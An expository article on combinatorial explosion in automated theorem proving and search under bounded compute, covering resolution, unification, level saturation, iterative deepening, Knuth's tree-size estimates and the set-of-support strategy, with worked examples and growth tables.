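# Combinatorial explosion in automated theorem proving and search under bounded compute

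## What a proof search does and why it grows

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find formal proofs. A user supplies axioms and a conjecture, and the program derives consequences by fixed rules until it finds a proof, has nothing new to derive, or runs out of time or memory. Each derived statement can combine with others to give more statements, so the possibilities multiply with every step. This is called combinatorial explosion, and it also affects programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal.

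In *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics*, Avigad traces the field to 1954, when Martin Davis programmed a decision procedure for integer arithmetic at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Davis admitted that it performed badly, though it proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. Two years later, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw introduced the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems using heuristics, rules that rank the options in a search but can be wrong. Most of today's strongest provers descend from a method that J. A. Robinson published in 1965.

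### Clauses, unification and one small proof

These provers work on clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each a basic statement or the negation of one, as in "A or B or not C". Variables in a clause stand for any object. A mechanical procedure turns any formula of first-order logic (the logic of objects, relations, "for all" and "there exists") into clauses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes, the procedure replaces "there exists" with a new function symbol, so "every x has some y related to it" becomes "x is related to f(x)", where f(x) stands for that y.

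The program then searches for a proof by contradiction. It adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and tries to derive the empty clause, which has no alternatives left and so cannot be true. This derivation is called a refutation. If the axioms are consistent, the contradiction must come from the negated conjecture, so the conjecture follows from the axioms. Schulz (2026), in *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*, describes this approach as still the predominant design among high-performance provers.

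Suppose f(x) means "the number two greater than x", so that f(0) is 2 and f(f(0)) is 4. Two axioms and the negation of "4 is even" make three clauses:

1. Even(0)
2. not Even(x) or Even(f(x))
3. not Even(f(f(0)))

Resolution is the rule that combines two clauses by cancelling a statement in one against its negation in the other. From "p or q" and "not q or r" it gives "p or r". Clauses 2 and 3 look ready for it, except that Even(f(x)) and Even(f(f(0))) are not the same expression. They become the same if x is f(0). Finding the substitution that makes two expressions match is unification. With x replaced by f(0), the two statements cancel and leave the other half of clause 2:

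4. not Even(f(0))

Clause 4 resolves with clause 2 again, this time with x replaced by 0:

5. not Even(0)

Clause 5 contradicts clause 1, and cancelling the two leaves the empty clause. The three steps together refute the claim that 4 is not even. In ordinary language, the argument is that 4 is even if 2 is, 2 is even if 0 is, and 0 is even.

The unification algorithm in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (Robinson, 1965) scans two expressions from the left to the first place where they differ. If one of the differing parts is a variable that does not occur in the other, the algorithm replaces that variable with the other part throughout and scans again; otherwise it reports that no match exists. Every substitution removes a variable, so the process always ends. The algorithm also makes only the substitutions needed for a match. To match R(x, f(a, y)) with R(b, z),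 it sets x to b and z to f(a, y) and leaves y open, whereas a cruder method would pick a value for y, perhaps the wrong one.

That restraint saves a great deal of computation. Earlier programs replaced variables with concrete terms first and then looked for contradictions. Robinson gives a pair of clauses that a single resolution step refutes. For the same pair, a program that generated concrete terms in order of nesting depth would have to produce more than 10⁶⁰ of them before reaching the ones it needed.

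### What a complete search guarantees

A complete search will find a solution if one exists, given unlimited time and memory. Robinson proved that resolution supports such a search. A procedure called level saturation resolves every clause with every other, round after round. If a finite set of clauses is contradictory, this produces the empty clause after finitely many rounds.

The guarantee covers only conjectures that follow from the axioms. Suppose the goal is instead "1 is even", where 1 is a name that the axioms don't mention. Clauses 1 and 2 stay the same, and the third clause becomes "not Even(1)". The program derives Even(f(0)), then Even(f(f(0))), and so on without end, and none of these cancels against the goal. Robinson discusses nearly the same pair of axioms and offers a rule that handles them by deleting any clause with an alternative that cannot cancel against anything in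 the other clauses. Here the rule removes "not Even(1)", then clause 2, then clause 1. No clauses are left, so no refutation exists and the program can stop.

No collection of such rules can handle every case. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, independently proved that no mechanical method decides, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Turing showed how to construct, for each computing machine, a formula that is provable exactly when that machine at some point prints the symbol 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0, which Turing had already shown to be impossible. Turing also described a machine that proves all the provable formulas one after another. Provability is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that a program can eventually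 confirm that a provable formula is provable but may run forever on one that is not. No program can compute from the conjecture alone how long to search before it is safe to give up.

Running a second search alongside the first, for a proof of the negation, does not always settle whether a formula is provable. Turing remarked that it would if every formula or its negation were provable, but for many formulas neither is. The two axioms above prove neither "1 is even" nor "1 is not even", so both searches could run forever. Copeland (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, writes that success brings certainty while "failure leaves us uncertain".

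How often this happens depends on the problems and the time allowed. Schulz ran the prover E on 19,351 first-order problems from TPTP, the field's standard test library, with 60 seconds of processor time per problem. In its baseline setting, E found 7,627 proofs. In another 973 cases it ran out of new clauses to derive, which shows that no refutation exists. The other 10,751 problems, more than half, were left with no answer either way. When Schulz pooled the baseline results with those of seven variants, each run under the same time limit, the number of problems settled rose from 8,600 to 10,216. At least 1,616 of the problems the baseline left unsettled could therefore be settled within the same time limit using different settings.

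Robinson points out that when clauses contain no variables, resolution introduces no new basic statements, so only finitely many clauses can appear and the search must end. It may still take far too long. Each basic statement can appear in a clause as it is, appear negated, or be absent, so n statements allow 3ⁿ different clauses, or about 3.5 billion for twenty statements.

### Proof length, search size and checking cost

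People who measure the difficulty of a proof may count the steps in the finished proof, the work the program did to find it, or the work needed to verify it. These measures can differ enormously.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a toy problem with four starting clauses: everything is P or Q, every P is R, every Q is R, and a particular object a is not R (the negated goal). Resolving all the clauses with each other derives 17 more before the search stops at the empty clause. The refutation uses three of these. The other 14 are dead ends or repeats, and "a is R" turns up six times. The article also shows a second refutation with four steps, each building on the one before. A search that went straight down that path would derive only four clauses, so the longer proof would take less work to find. The waste is far greater on real problems. *Extending E Prover with Similarity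 Based Clause Selection Strategies (2016)* notes that the inferences in the final proof are often "only a tiny portion" of those the prover performed.

The search space is everything a given method could generate from a given problem, so it depends on the method as well as the problem. In November 2024, volunteers were using provers to establish which algebraic equations imply which others. In one of their online discussions (Tsyrklevich, Bolan and Goens, 2024), a participant reported that the prover Vampire had taken 2.8 and 3.6 seconds on two implications, but a tenth of a second or less on nearly all the rest. Another prover, E, proved each of the two in about 0.01 seconds. Tsyrklevich concluded that which implications were "hardest" now depended partly on the prover, and Bolan suggested also measuring proof length. Proof length is less sensitive to hardware, but the length of the proof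 Vampire finds still depends partly on how Vampire searches.

Checking a proof is a different task from searching for one. Robinson defines a refutation as a finite list of clauses ending in the empty clause, in which every entry is either a starting clause or follows by resolution from two earlier ones. A checker tests each entry in order and never has to choose what to derive next. Its work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list and the size of the clauses.

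The Robbins problem is a full-scale example of all this. The question, open since the 1930s, was whether three particular equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In October 1996 EQP, a prover at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof that they do. McCune (1996) reports in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that the successful search took about 8 days and used about 30 megabytes of memory. The US Department of Energy gives the proof's length as 15 steps, short enough to verify by hand. McCune did not rely on hand verification, because he considered proofs from programs always questionable. EQP could not write out its proof in the detail a checker needs, so McCune used that proof to guide a second prover, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter wrote a full record, which a very simple program checked. A record that a simple program can check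 without repeating the search is called a certificate.

The published figure of 8 days understates the computing time needed to solve the problem, because it covers only the run that worked. In a statement that Mathesis Universalis (1997) reprinted, McCune explains that the user "made many computer runs", looked at the output, adjusted the settings and ran the program again.

Copeland reports from a letter of about 1940 that Turing saw no essential difference between a machine that checks proofs and one that finds them. With unlimited compute, this view is easy to defend, because a checker given every possible string of symbols, in order of length, will eventually accept a proof of the conjecture if one exists. In practice, finding a proof is much harder than checking one because there are so many candidates. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100.

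### The arithmetic of depth

Suppose each position in a search offers b next steps on average, where b is called the branching factor. One step from the start there are b positions, two steps away there are b × b, and d steps away there are bᵈ. With b = 10, the last level holds nine tenths of all positions, so a search that tries every possibility spends most of its time at the greatest depth it reaches.

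With b = 10 and a machine that examines a billion positions a second, the times are these:

| Depth | Positions at that depth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 12 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 18 | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3,000 years |

Solving the formula for depth shows how deep a search can go within a budget, which is any limit on its time, memory, operations, tokens or money. If the budget allows N positions, an exhaustive search reaches a depth of about log N ÷ log b. Multiplying the budget by a thousand therefore adds log 1,000 ÷ log b levels, which is about ten levels when b is 2, three when b is 10, and one and a half when b is 100.

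Changes to the search itself can save far more time than faster hardware. Halving the branching factor from 10 to 5 cuts a search of depth 20 from 3,000 years to a little over a day. If someone instead supplies a correct halfway point, with the branching factor still at 10, the search becomes two searches of depth 10, which together take about 20 seconds. The Robbins problem had a halfway point of this kind. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved by hand that a certain simpler condition would be enough to settle the problem, and EQP spent its 8 days deriving that condition.

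In resolution, the number of available steps rises as the search goes on, because a new clause can combine with any clause already present, and n clauses make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A tree with a fixed number of branches at each node is therefore only a rough model of resolution, and the search can grow faster than bᵈ.

### What a budget leaves open

Estimating the compute a search will need helps people set a budget or judge what someone else's search achieved with one. The formula is of limited help here because the depth of the proof is usually unknown and small errors in the branching factor b compound with depth. If b is 12 instead of 10, a search to depth 20 takes 38 times the estimated compute.

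When a proof comes with a certificate, others can check it with little computation, however much the search required. A search that ran out of time produces no comparable evidence, so an outsider cannot tell from the reported failure alone whether the conjecture is false, the proof is long, or the settings were poor.

The hardest task is to bound in advance what a machine with a given compute budget could achieve. An exhaustive search limited to 10¹⁵ positions, with ten options at each, will not get past depth 15. But a program that picked the right option every time would reach a proof at depth 20 after examining only 20 positions. The budget therefore limits what the machine can rule out by trying everything, but how much it limits what the machine can find depends on how well the machine chooses among the options.

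## Estimating the size of a complete search

A complete search omits nothing, so its size can be calculated, or at least estimated by sampling, before running it. The usual complete search for resolution is level saturation, a name that has had two meanings. In Robinson's papers of 1963 and 1965, it meant replacing variables with every term up to a given nesting depth and testing the results for a contradiction. In later textbooks, it means the round-by-round search already described, which forms every resolvent (the clause that a resolution step produces). Both searches grow explosively, but at very different rates.

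### Substituting every term

The older method is based on Herbrand's theorem, from Jacques Herbrand's 1930 thesis. An instance of a clause is a copy with variable-free terms in place of its variables. By the theorem, a set of clauses is contradictory exactly when some finite set of its instances is. The terms come from the Herbrand universe, the set of all variable-free terms built from the constants and function symbols in the clauses. If the clauses contain no constant, the method adds one, say a. Level 0 of the universe contains only the constants. Each later level contains the constants and every term whose arguments all come from the level before.

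The program substitutes the terms of level 0 in every possible way and tests the instances for a contradiction. If it finds none, it moves on to level 1, and so on. Zanardini's *Implementations of Herbrand's Theorem* explains that two well-known procedures from 1960 can generate instances this way and differ only in the test. Paul Gilmore's procedure lists every way to pick one alternative from each instance, then looks for a contradiction in every entry. Thirty instances with two alternatives each give about a billion entries. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam's procedure simplifies the instances instead. If an instance consists of a single statement, that statement must be true, so the procedure drops every instance containing it and strikes its negation from the rest. When no simplification applies, it picks a statement and tries both truth values. Robinson reports that on one problem, Gilmore's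 program had no answer after 21 minutes on an IBM 704, while the Davis–Putnam procedure took 30 minutes by hand.

A better test doesn't reduce the number of terms, however. Zanardini works through a problem from Robinson's 1963 paper, about an associative operation for which the equations x·a = b and a·y = b always have solutions. The goal is to prove that some element e satisfies x·e = x for every x. The clauses use three functions of two arguments and one function of one argument, so if one level has N terms, the next has 1 + N + 3N². Starting from one constant, levels 0 to 3 have 1, 5, 81 and 19,765 terms. The refutation needs four terms, but one of them first appears at level 3. With only those four terms, the clauses have 8,244 instances, of which the refutation uses four. With all the terms of level 3, they have about 10²⁶.

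Robinson remarked that a "benevolent and omniscient demon" who supplied the right terms would remove the difficulty. The mathematician using his 1963 program had to supply those terms.

### Robinson's two clauses

In a more extreme example from the 1965 paper, a single resolution step refutes a pair of clauses. Q is an arbitrary relation among six objects.

1. Q(x, g(x), y, h(x, y), z, k(x, y, z))
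2. not Q(u, v, e(v), w, f(v, w), t)

The functions e and g take one argument, f and h take two, and k takes three. There is no constant, so the method adds a. If one level has N terms, the next has the constant, 2N terms that begin with e or g, 2N² that begin with f or h, and N³ that begin with k:

next level = 1 + 2N + 2N² + N³

| Level | Terms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 301 |
| 3 | 27,452,706 |
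| 4 | about 2 × 10²² |
| 5 | about 9 × 10⁶⁶ |

The cube soon dominates, so the number of digits roughly triples at each level. At a billion terms a second, a program would list level 3 in about 0.03 seconds and level 4 in about 650,000 years. No contradiction appears before level 5, where the four-variable second clause has about 6 × 10²⁶⁷ instances. Robinson gave rounded orders of magnitude of 10⁶⁴ terms and 10²⁵⁶ instances.

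The resolution step that refutes the pair needs only one replacement at each position:

| Position | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Replacement | Level if x is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | u | u = x | 0 |
| 2 | g(x) | v | v = g(x) | 1 |
| 3 | y | e(v) | y = e(g(x)) | 2 |
| 4 | h(x, y) | w | w = h(x, e(g(x))) | 3 |
| 5 | z | f(v, w) | z = f(g(x), h(x, e(g(x)))) | 4 |
| 6 | k(x, y, z) | t | t = k(x, y, z), with y and z as above | 5 |

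After six replacements the statements are identical except for the "not". They cancel and leave the empty clause.

The last column shows why enumeration takes so long. Each replacement nests the previous ones one function deeper, so the sixth term belongs to level 5. A program that works level by level must first build all the other terms of that depth. Unification builds one term per position, because the clauses determine the term. It also leaves x as a variable, so one step covers every instance that differs only in x.

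In *Logic and Logic Programming*, Robinson recalls encountering combinatorial explosion when he programmed the Davis–Putnam procedure at Argonne in the early 1960s. He then learned from a paper by Dag Prawitz that a program could compute the substitutions it needed instead of generating candidates and testing them.

### Forming every resolvent

In the textbook sense, a level is a round of resolution. Kowalski, in *Search Strategies for Theorem-Proving*, gives the starting clauses level 0 and every derived clause a level one higher than the higher of its parents' levels. Level saturation generates all the clauses of one level before any of the next. A simple way to do so uses a list of clauses and two pointers:

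1. Set both pointers to the first clause.
2. Resolve the two clauses they mark, if possible, and add each new resolvent to the end of the list. If both pointers mark the same clause, resolve it with a copy of itself whose variables have new names.
3. If the inner pointer is behind the outer one, move it forward one place. Otherwise, move the outer pointer forward one place and return the inner one to the front.
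4. Repeat from step 2 until the empty clause appears or the outer pointer passes the end of the list.

The version in the University of Texas at Austin's *Resolution Strategies* starts the outer pointer at the negated goal, so it skips pairs in which both clauses come before the goal. According to the notes, the method generates many duplicates.

For example, the proof that 4 is even starts from the clauses Even(0), "not Even(x) or Even(f(x))" and "not Even(f(f(0)))", where f adds two. The first round gives three new clauses: Even(f(0)), "not Even(f(0))", and a rule that adds four, from resolving the second clause with itself. A full second round gives six more, including the empty clause. The refutation uses three of these nine clauses. One step forward from 0 and one step backward from 4 both reach 2, and a third step resolves the two results into the empty clause, so the depth is two.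 The refutation given earlier, which works back from the goal alone, also has three steps, but they form a single chain of depth three.

Counting pairs gives an upper limit on growth. A set of n clauses has n(n + 1)/2 possible pairs, including each clause paired with a copy of itself. If no pair gives more than r resolvents, a round adds at most r × n(n + 1)/2 clauses. With r = 1 and three starting clauses, the limits on the total after successive rounds are 9, 54, 1,539, about 1.2 million and about 7 × 10¹¹. Once n is large, each round roughly squares the limit, which roughly doubles its number of digits.

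The formula gives an upper limit, and actual searches usually stay well below it because most pairs have nothing to cancel. In the example, the totals were 6 and 12, against limits of 9 and 54. Running the first few rounds and recording their sizes is therefore more informative than using the formula, though early rounds may still understate later growth.

Even without the explosion of terms, the number of clauses still explodes. In *The Search Efficiency of Theorem Proving Strategies*, Plaisted (1994) modelled resolution in the same way, as rounds that each add all the resolvents of the current set, and examined how large the set can become as the problem grows. He studied mainly simple problems without variables, where unification plays no part. Most of the common strategies he analysed either produced exponentially large search spaces or avoided them only by ignoring which statement was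 to be proved.

### What an exhausted level establishes

Level saturation requires a lot of computation, but it is complete, and the first refutation it finds has the least possible depth. Each time it finishes level n without deriving the empty clause, it also proves that the input clauses have no resolution refutation of depth n or less.

Finishing level 10 without finding a refutation excludes every refutation of up to ten steps, because a refutation can't be deeper than its number of steps. It also excludes longer, branching refutations of depth 10 or less, which can have as many as 1,023 steps. This result holds only for the rule and the clauses that the program used. A different proof system might have a short proof where resolution has none.

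The program must also have finished the level. If the budget runs out before the program finishes level 8, the search has ruled out only refutations of depth 7 or less. A program that deletes clauses to save memory loses the guarantee unless someone has proved that the deletions preserve completeness. Kowalski cites such a proof for subsumption, the deletion of a clause when a more general one is present, provided that the program deletes only after finishing each level.

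For some goals, such as "1 is even" in the earlier example, plain level saturation can rule out a proof at depth 5, then at depth 6, and so on forever, without determining whether the goal is provable.

A search can be complete without working strictly level by level. Kowalski (1970), in *Studies in the Completeness and Efficiency of Theorem-Proving by Resolution*, separates the inference rules, which determine what derivations exist, from the search strategy, which determines the order in which they are generated. Robinson's completeness proof used level saturation, but it carries over to any strategy that eventually generates every derivation. A different order may lose the guarantees that the first proof found has the least depth and that exhausting a level without finding a proof rules out any proof up to that depth.

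### Iterative deepening

Memory often runs out before time does. Breadth-first search works level by level and has to store a whole level to produce the next. If it generates a billion positions a second and stores each in eight bytes, it fills a terabyte in about two minutes. With ten options at each position, it will have just passed depth 11 by then.

A depth-first search follows one line of steps to a fixed limit, backs up to the last choice and tries the next option. It stores only the current line, so its memory use grows in proportion to the depth. But the user has to choose the limit, and the search misses the solution if the limit is too low. With too high a limit, the search can spend most of its time at depths far beyond a shallow solution, and the first solution it finds may not be the shortest.

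Iterative deepening runs a depth-first search to depth 1, discards everything, runs another to depth 2, and continues until it finds a solution. This looks wasteful because it repeats all the early work, but most positions lie at the bottom of the tree. With ten options at each step, one search to depth 5 generates 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 positions. Iterative deepening generates the first level five times, the second four times and so on:

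5 × 10 + 4 × 100 + 3 × 1,000 + 2 × 10,000 + 100,000 = 123,450

The repetition adds about 11 per cent to the work. Korf (1985) proves in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* that for a branching factor b the total stays below bᵈ × (1 − 1/b)⁻², where d is the depth of the shortest solution. The multiplier does not depend on depth, and is 4 when b is 2 and about 1.23 when b is 10.

Korf also shows that no search without extra information can do much better on a tree. If a program has only the starting point, the possible steps and a test for solutions, any position it skips at depth d might be the only solution, so in the worst case it must examine all bᵈ of them. Like breadth-first search, iterative deepening finds a shortest solution first, and each pass that finishes without finding a solution rules out all solutions up to that depth.

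The method works badly as b approaches 1, because the bottom level no longer dominates and the multiplier grows without limit. It also repeats work when many paths lead to the same position, because it keeps no record of the positions it has visited. Suppose two different steps lead from each position to the next. A depth-first search to depth 30 then follows more than a billion paths through only 31 positions.

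A resolution prover can't simply discard earlier clauses, because it resolves later clauses against them and often derives the same clause in several ways. Iterative deepening suits planners and provers that extend one partial proof at a time.

### Sampling a tree before searching it

The formula bᵈ needs an average branching factor, which is hard to guess when some branches die quickly and others spread. Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, describes a way to estimate the size of such a tree from a few random descents. Start at the root, count the available options, pick one at random, count the options there, and continue to a dead end. If the counts along the way were d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, the estimate is

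1 + d₀ + d₀d₁ + d₀d₁d₂ + …

Each term estimates the number of positions on one level, as if every position on the level above had as many options as the one the walk visited.

Take a tree whose root has two branches. The first is a dead end, and the second leads to three dead ends, so the tree has six positions. A walk into the first branch gives an estimate of 1 + 2 = 3, and a walk into the second gives 1 + 2 + 2 × 3 = 9. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 6, the correct size.

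The average is correct for every finite tree. Suppose a walk can reach a position only by choosing the right branch out of two, then the right branch out of three. One walk in six reaches that position, and the formula then counts it as six positions, so its average count is one.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be useless when it comes from a small sample. Suppose a search has 20 levels, each with two options, one a dead end and the other leading on. The tree has 41 positions. Half of all walks stop after one step and give an estimate of 3. About one walk in 500,000 reaches the bottom and gives an estimate of 2,097,151. The average over all possible walks is exactly 41, but it depends on rare, huge values that a sample of ten or a hundred walks will almost certainly miss. Most small samples will therefore give estimates that are too low, and a few will give estimates that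 are far too high.

Knuth's estimates of search tree size were more accurate than he had feared. His largest test was a chess puzzle, to find the longest path a knight can take without crossing its own track. The first ten random walks gave estimates from 311 positions to 58.7 billion, with an average of 6.7 billion. The next ten averaged 0.68 billion. After 1,000 walks, which took about 30 seconds of computer time, the average was 3.12 billion, and a full search later counted 3.14 billion. Knuth acknowledged that this result might have been unusually lucky. It probably was, because the first 100 estimates had a standard deviation of about 6.7 billion, which implies a typical error of about 0.2 billion for an average of 1,000. Still, across dozens of applications, ten walks almost always gave him the right order of magnitude, which is often enough to decide whether to start a search.

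*Stochastic Enumeration Method for Counting Trees* (Vaisman and Kroese, 2017) notes that the variance can make the estimator ineffective on some trees. One remedy is to send more walks into the branches that look largest and divide by the probability of each choice, which keeps the average correct. Knuth proves that if the probabilities were proportional to the true costs of the branches, every walk would return the exact answer. Nobody knows those costs beforehand, but a rough guess can reduce the variance.

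A proof search tree may be infinitely deep, so the user sets a depth limit before using the method to estimate the size of the tree above it. Repeating the estimate at successive limits shows roughly how deep the search can go and still be completed within the compute budget.

The estimate predicts how much work a complete search would take, but it gives almost no information about whether a solution exists. In the chess puzzle, none of the 1,000 walks got beyond level 27, so the estimate for every deeper level was zero. The full search found more than seven million positions on level 28 alone. The goal of the puzzle was to find the longest paths, and there were eight, all ending on level 36.

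## Restricting the search to the goal: set of support

Level saturation combines axioms with each other whether or not the results have anything to do with the conjecture. Wos, Robinson and Carson (1965), in *Efficiency and Completeness of the Set of Support Strategy in Theorem Proving*, introduced a rule that prevents this. (This Robinson is George Robinson, not the J. A. Robinson who introduced resolution.)

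The strategy splits the starting clauses into two parts. One part, A, must be satisfiable, meaning all its clauses can be true together. The other part, the set of support, usually contains the clauses of the negated conjecture. The program may resolve two clauses only if at least one of them is in the set of support, so it never resolves two clauses of A with each other. Every clause it derives joins the set of support. *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation* (Bonacina, 2022) explains that Wos had the axioms of mathematical theories in mind for A. If these are consistent, any refutation must use the negated conjecture.

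Every clause derived this way descends from the set of support. If that set contains only the negated conjecture, the strategy is goal-sensitive, a term for methods that derive only, or mainly, clauses that depend on the statement to be proved. For a conjecture of the form "if X then Y", the user can put only the negation of Y in the set of support and leave X with the axioms, provided that X and the axioms are satisfiable together.

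In the earlier proof that 4 is even, two rounds of level saturation derived nine clauses. With "not Even(f(f(0)))" as the set of support, the program derives only three: "not Even(f(0))", "not Even(0)" and the empty clause. Level saturation runs forever on the goal "1 is even", but with "not Even(1)" as the set of support, the search ends at once because that clause doesn't resolve with either axiom. Because the two axioms are satisfiable, this proves that no refutation exists.

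### Why completeness survives

Wos and Robinson (1968), in *Paramodulation and Set of Support*, prove completeness by changing the order of the steps in a refutation. Suppose A contains the first two of these clauses and the third is the set of support:

1. not P or Q
2. not Q or R
3. not R

An unrestricted search might resolve clauses 1 and 2 to get "not P or R", then use clause 3 to get "not P". The first step breaks the rule. The program can reach the same result by resolving clause 3 with clause 2 to get "not Q", then using clause 1 to get "not P". Both of these steps involve a supported clause.

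Sometimes the statement that the supported clause cancels appears in both clauses from A. The supported clause must then resolve with each of them before the two results resolve with each other, so three steps replace two. The new order always gives either the original clause or the same clause with some of its alternatives removed, which is at least as useful. Repeating the exchange removes all the forbidden steps. The argument requires the refutation to use the set of support, which it must do because A is satisfiable.

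Without that guarantee, the strategy can fail on a trivial problem. Let A contain P and "not P", and let the set of support contain only "not Q". Resolving the two clauses of A would give the empty clause immediately, but the rule forbids it. The clause "not Q" resolves with neither of them, so the search ends without a refutation even though the clauses are contradictory.

The contradiction may be harder to see. In an example from Wos and Robinson, A contains these clauses: a has some property, b lacks it, and a equals b. They are satisfiable if "equals" can stand for any relation, but not if it must mean equality.

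A can also become contradictory during the search. *On First-Order Model-Based Reasoning* (Bonacina, Furbach and Sofronie-Stokkermans, 2015) gives an example in which A contains "not P" and "P or Q", and the set of support contains "not Q". Provers often simplify a clause by removing an alternative that another clause rules out. Here "not Q" reduces "P or Q" to P. If the program leaves P in A, then A contains both P and "not P", and no permitted step remains. If it moves P to the set of support, the next step completes the refutation.

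Haifani, Tourret and Weidenbach, in *Generalized Completeness for SOS Resolution*, found that the strategy is complete if and only if some clause in the set of support occurs in a resolution refutation of the whole set. Contradictory axioms therefore don't make the strategy incomplete if the negated conjecture also occurs in a refutation. But a search supported only by the negated conjecture is not a reliable way to check whether the axioms contradict each other.

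### A chain of 20 statements

Take 20 statements, P₁ to P₂₀, each of which implies the next. Asserting the first and denying the last gives 21 clauses: P₁, the 19 implications, and "not P₂₀".

Unrestricted resolution can join any two neighbouring stretches of the chain. For instance, it derives "P₃ implies P₉" from "P₃ implies P₅" and "P₅ implies P₉". It can derive 210 clauses this way, including the empty clause, which spans the whole chain. Each round of level saturation can double the longest stretch, so the longest covers 16 of the original clauses after four rounds and all 21 after five.

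With "not P₂₀" as the set of support, the program derives "not P₁₉", then "not P₁₈", and so on back to "not P₁", which contradicts P₁.

| Round | New clauses, unrestricted | New clauses, supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 37 | 1 |
| 3 | 62 | 1 |
| 4 | 76 | 1 |
| 5 | 15, including the empty clause | 1 |
| 6 to 20 | none | 1 per round, ending with the empty clause |
| Total | 210 | 20 |

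Both refutations have 20 steps, because each step merges two clauses into one and there are 21 to merge. In the unrestricted refutation, many steps are independent, so the depth is only 5. In the supported refutation, each step after the first uses the result of the previous one, so the depth is 20. The restricted search derives fewer clauses but has to go deeper. With 1,000 statements, the unrestricted search would derive 500,500 clauses and reach the contradiction at depth 10, while the supported search would derive 1,000 clauses and reach it at depth 1,000.

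The saving grows if the axioms include irrelevant material. Suppose they also contain a second, unrelated chain of 20 statements, with the first asserted and none denied. Unrestricted resolution derives another 190 clauses from it in the same five rounds, while the supported search derives none.

The extra depth can make the search much larger, however. The chain is an easy case because only one axiom leads to each statement. If two axioms led to each statement, each from a different earlier statement, the 19th step back from the last statement would reach about 520,000 statements.

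Depth also rises when a goal has several parts. *Properties and Extensions of Alternating Path Relevance* (Plaisted, 2019) gives an example in which p follows from q₁, q₂ and q₃ together, each q follows from two of six facts, and the set of support is "not p". No clause is more than three links from the goal, but the supported refutation is ten steps deep because it has to remove ten statements one at a time. Hyperresolution cancels all the negated alternatives of a clause in one step and keeps only the final result. It takes three rounds, deriving the three q's in the first, p in the second, and the contradiction in the third. The difference grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each statement depended on two others through ten layers, the supported refutation would need 2,047 steps in a row and hyperresolution would need 11 rounds.

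### Bounds on depth and length

Wos also proposed two refinements that make the search smaller but incomplete. A level bound excludes clauses whose derivation is deeper than a chosen limit, and a literal bound excludes clauses with more than a chosen number of literals.

A level bound of 10 would block the only supported refutation of the 20-statement chain, even though an unrestricted search would succeed at depth 5. The user therefore can't carry a sensible depth limit over from one strategy to the other. A literal bound of 1 would not block the chain's refutation, because no supported clause has more than one literal. But in Plaisted's example, a literal bound of 3 would block every supported refutation. After the first step the program has the clause "not q₁ or not q₂ or not q₃", and replacing any one of the q's with its two facts makes a clause of four literals. A bound of 4 is enough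 if the program finishes with each q before starting on the next.

Limiting the number of literals in a clause doesn't ensure that the search will end, either, because every clause in the endless series that starts from Even(0) has only one literal.

Bonacina notes that researchers commonly prove a strategy complete and then include incomplete versions of it in their provers, because these can prove more theorems in practice.

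### Choosing where to start

Clauses other than the negated conjecture can also serve as the set of support. Forward support consists of the clauses without negated alternatives, so the program works from known facts towards the goal. Backward support consists of the clauses in which every alternative is negated. The negated conjecture is often the only such clause, but axioms such as "x is not less than x" can also qualify.

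Both choices guarantee that A is satisfiable. Under forward support, every clause in A has at least one negated alternative, so all of A is true if every basic statement is false. Under backward support, it is true if every basic statement is true. User support allows any choice that leaves the remaining clauses satisfiable, but the user has to know that they are satisfiable. The original strategy of Wos and colleagues is a case of user support.

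On the 20-statement chain alone, forward and backward support both derive 20 clauses. With the irrelevant second chain added, backward support still derives 20, but forward support derives 39, because it also works through the second chain.

### When backward search explodes

Backward search can derive far more clauses than forward search if a goal has many parts and each part has several possible proofs. Suppose a goal requires G₁ through G₂₀, and each Gᵢ follows from Bᵢ and also from Cᵢ. Each backward step replaces one G with the corresponding B or C, so each of the 20 places in the clause can hold any of three statements. The program can derive about 3.5 billion clauses before using any facts. Working through the G's in a fixed order reduces this to about 2.1 million. If the axioms include all the B's, forward hyperresolution needs to derive only the 20 G's and then the empty clause.

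Plaisted's 1994 analysis compared strategies on propositional Horn clauses, which contain no variables and have at most one alternative that is not negated. For example, "R if P and Q" is a Horn clause because it can be written as "not P or not Q or R". For each strategy, Plaisted calculated how the numbers of rounds, separate branches, and clauses held at once grow with problem size. The table gives the worst-case growth of whichever measure grows fastest.

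| Strategy | Goal-sensitive | Worst-case growth |
|---|---|---|
| Forward hyperresolution | no | linear |
| Resolution on the highest-ranked statement in each clause | no | exponential |
| Resolution with backward support | yes | exponential |
| Model elimination | yes | exponential |
| Model elimination with stored results | yes | linear |
| Problem reduction formats with caching | yes | linear |
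| Clause linking with backward support | yes | linear |

Model elimination replaces a goal with subgoals and backtracks when it gets stuck. It keeps no general database of clauses, so it may solve the same subgoal repeatedly. Caching stores the outcome for each subgoal so the program doesn't repeat the work. On Horn clauses, this removes the exponential growth from model elimination, the related method MESON, and Plaisted's two "problem reduction formats", which also work back from goals to subgoals. Clause linking avoids this growth by creating instances of the clauses and testing them with propositional methods.

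These workarounds have drawbacks. The efficient versions of model elimination and MESON are incomplete for first-order logic in general. The problem reduction formats are complete but become inefficient on non-Horn clauses. Clause linking sometimes has to keep special cases of more general clauses it already has.

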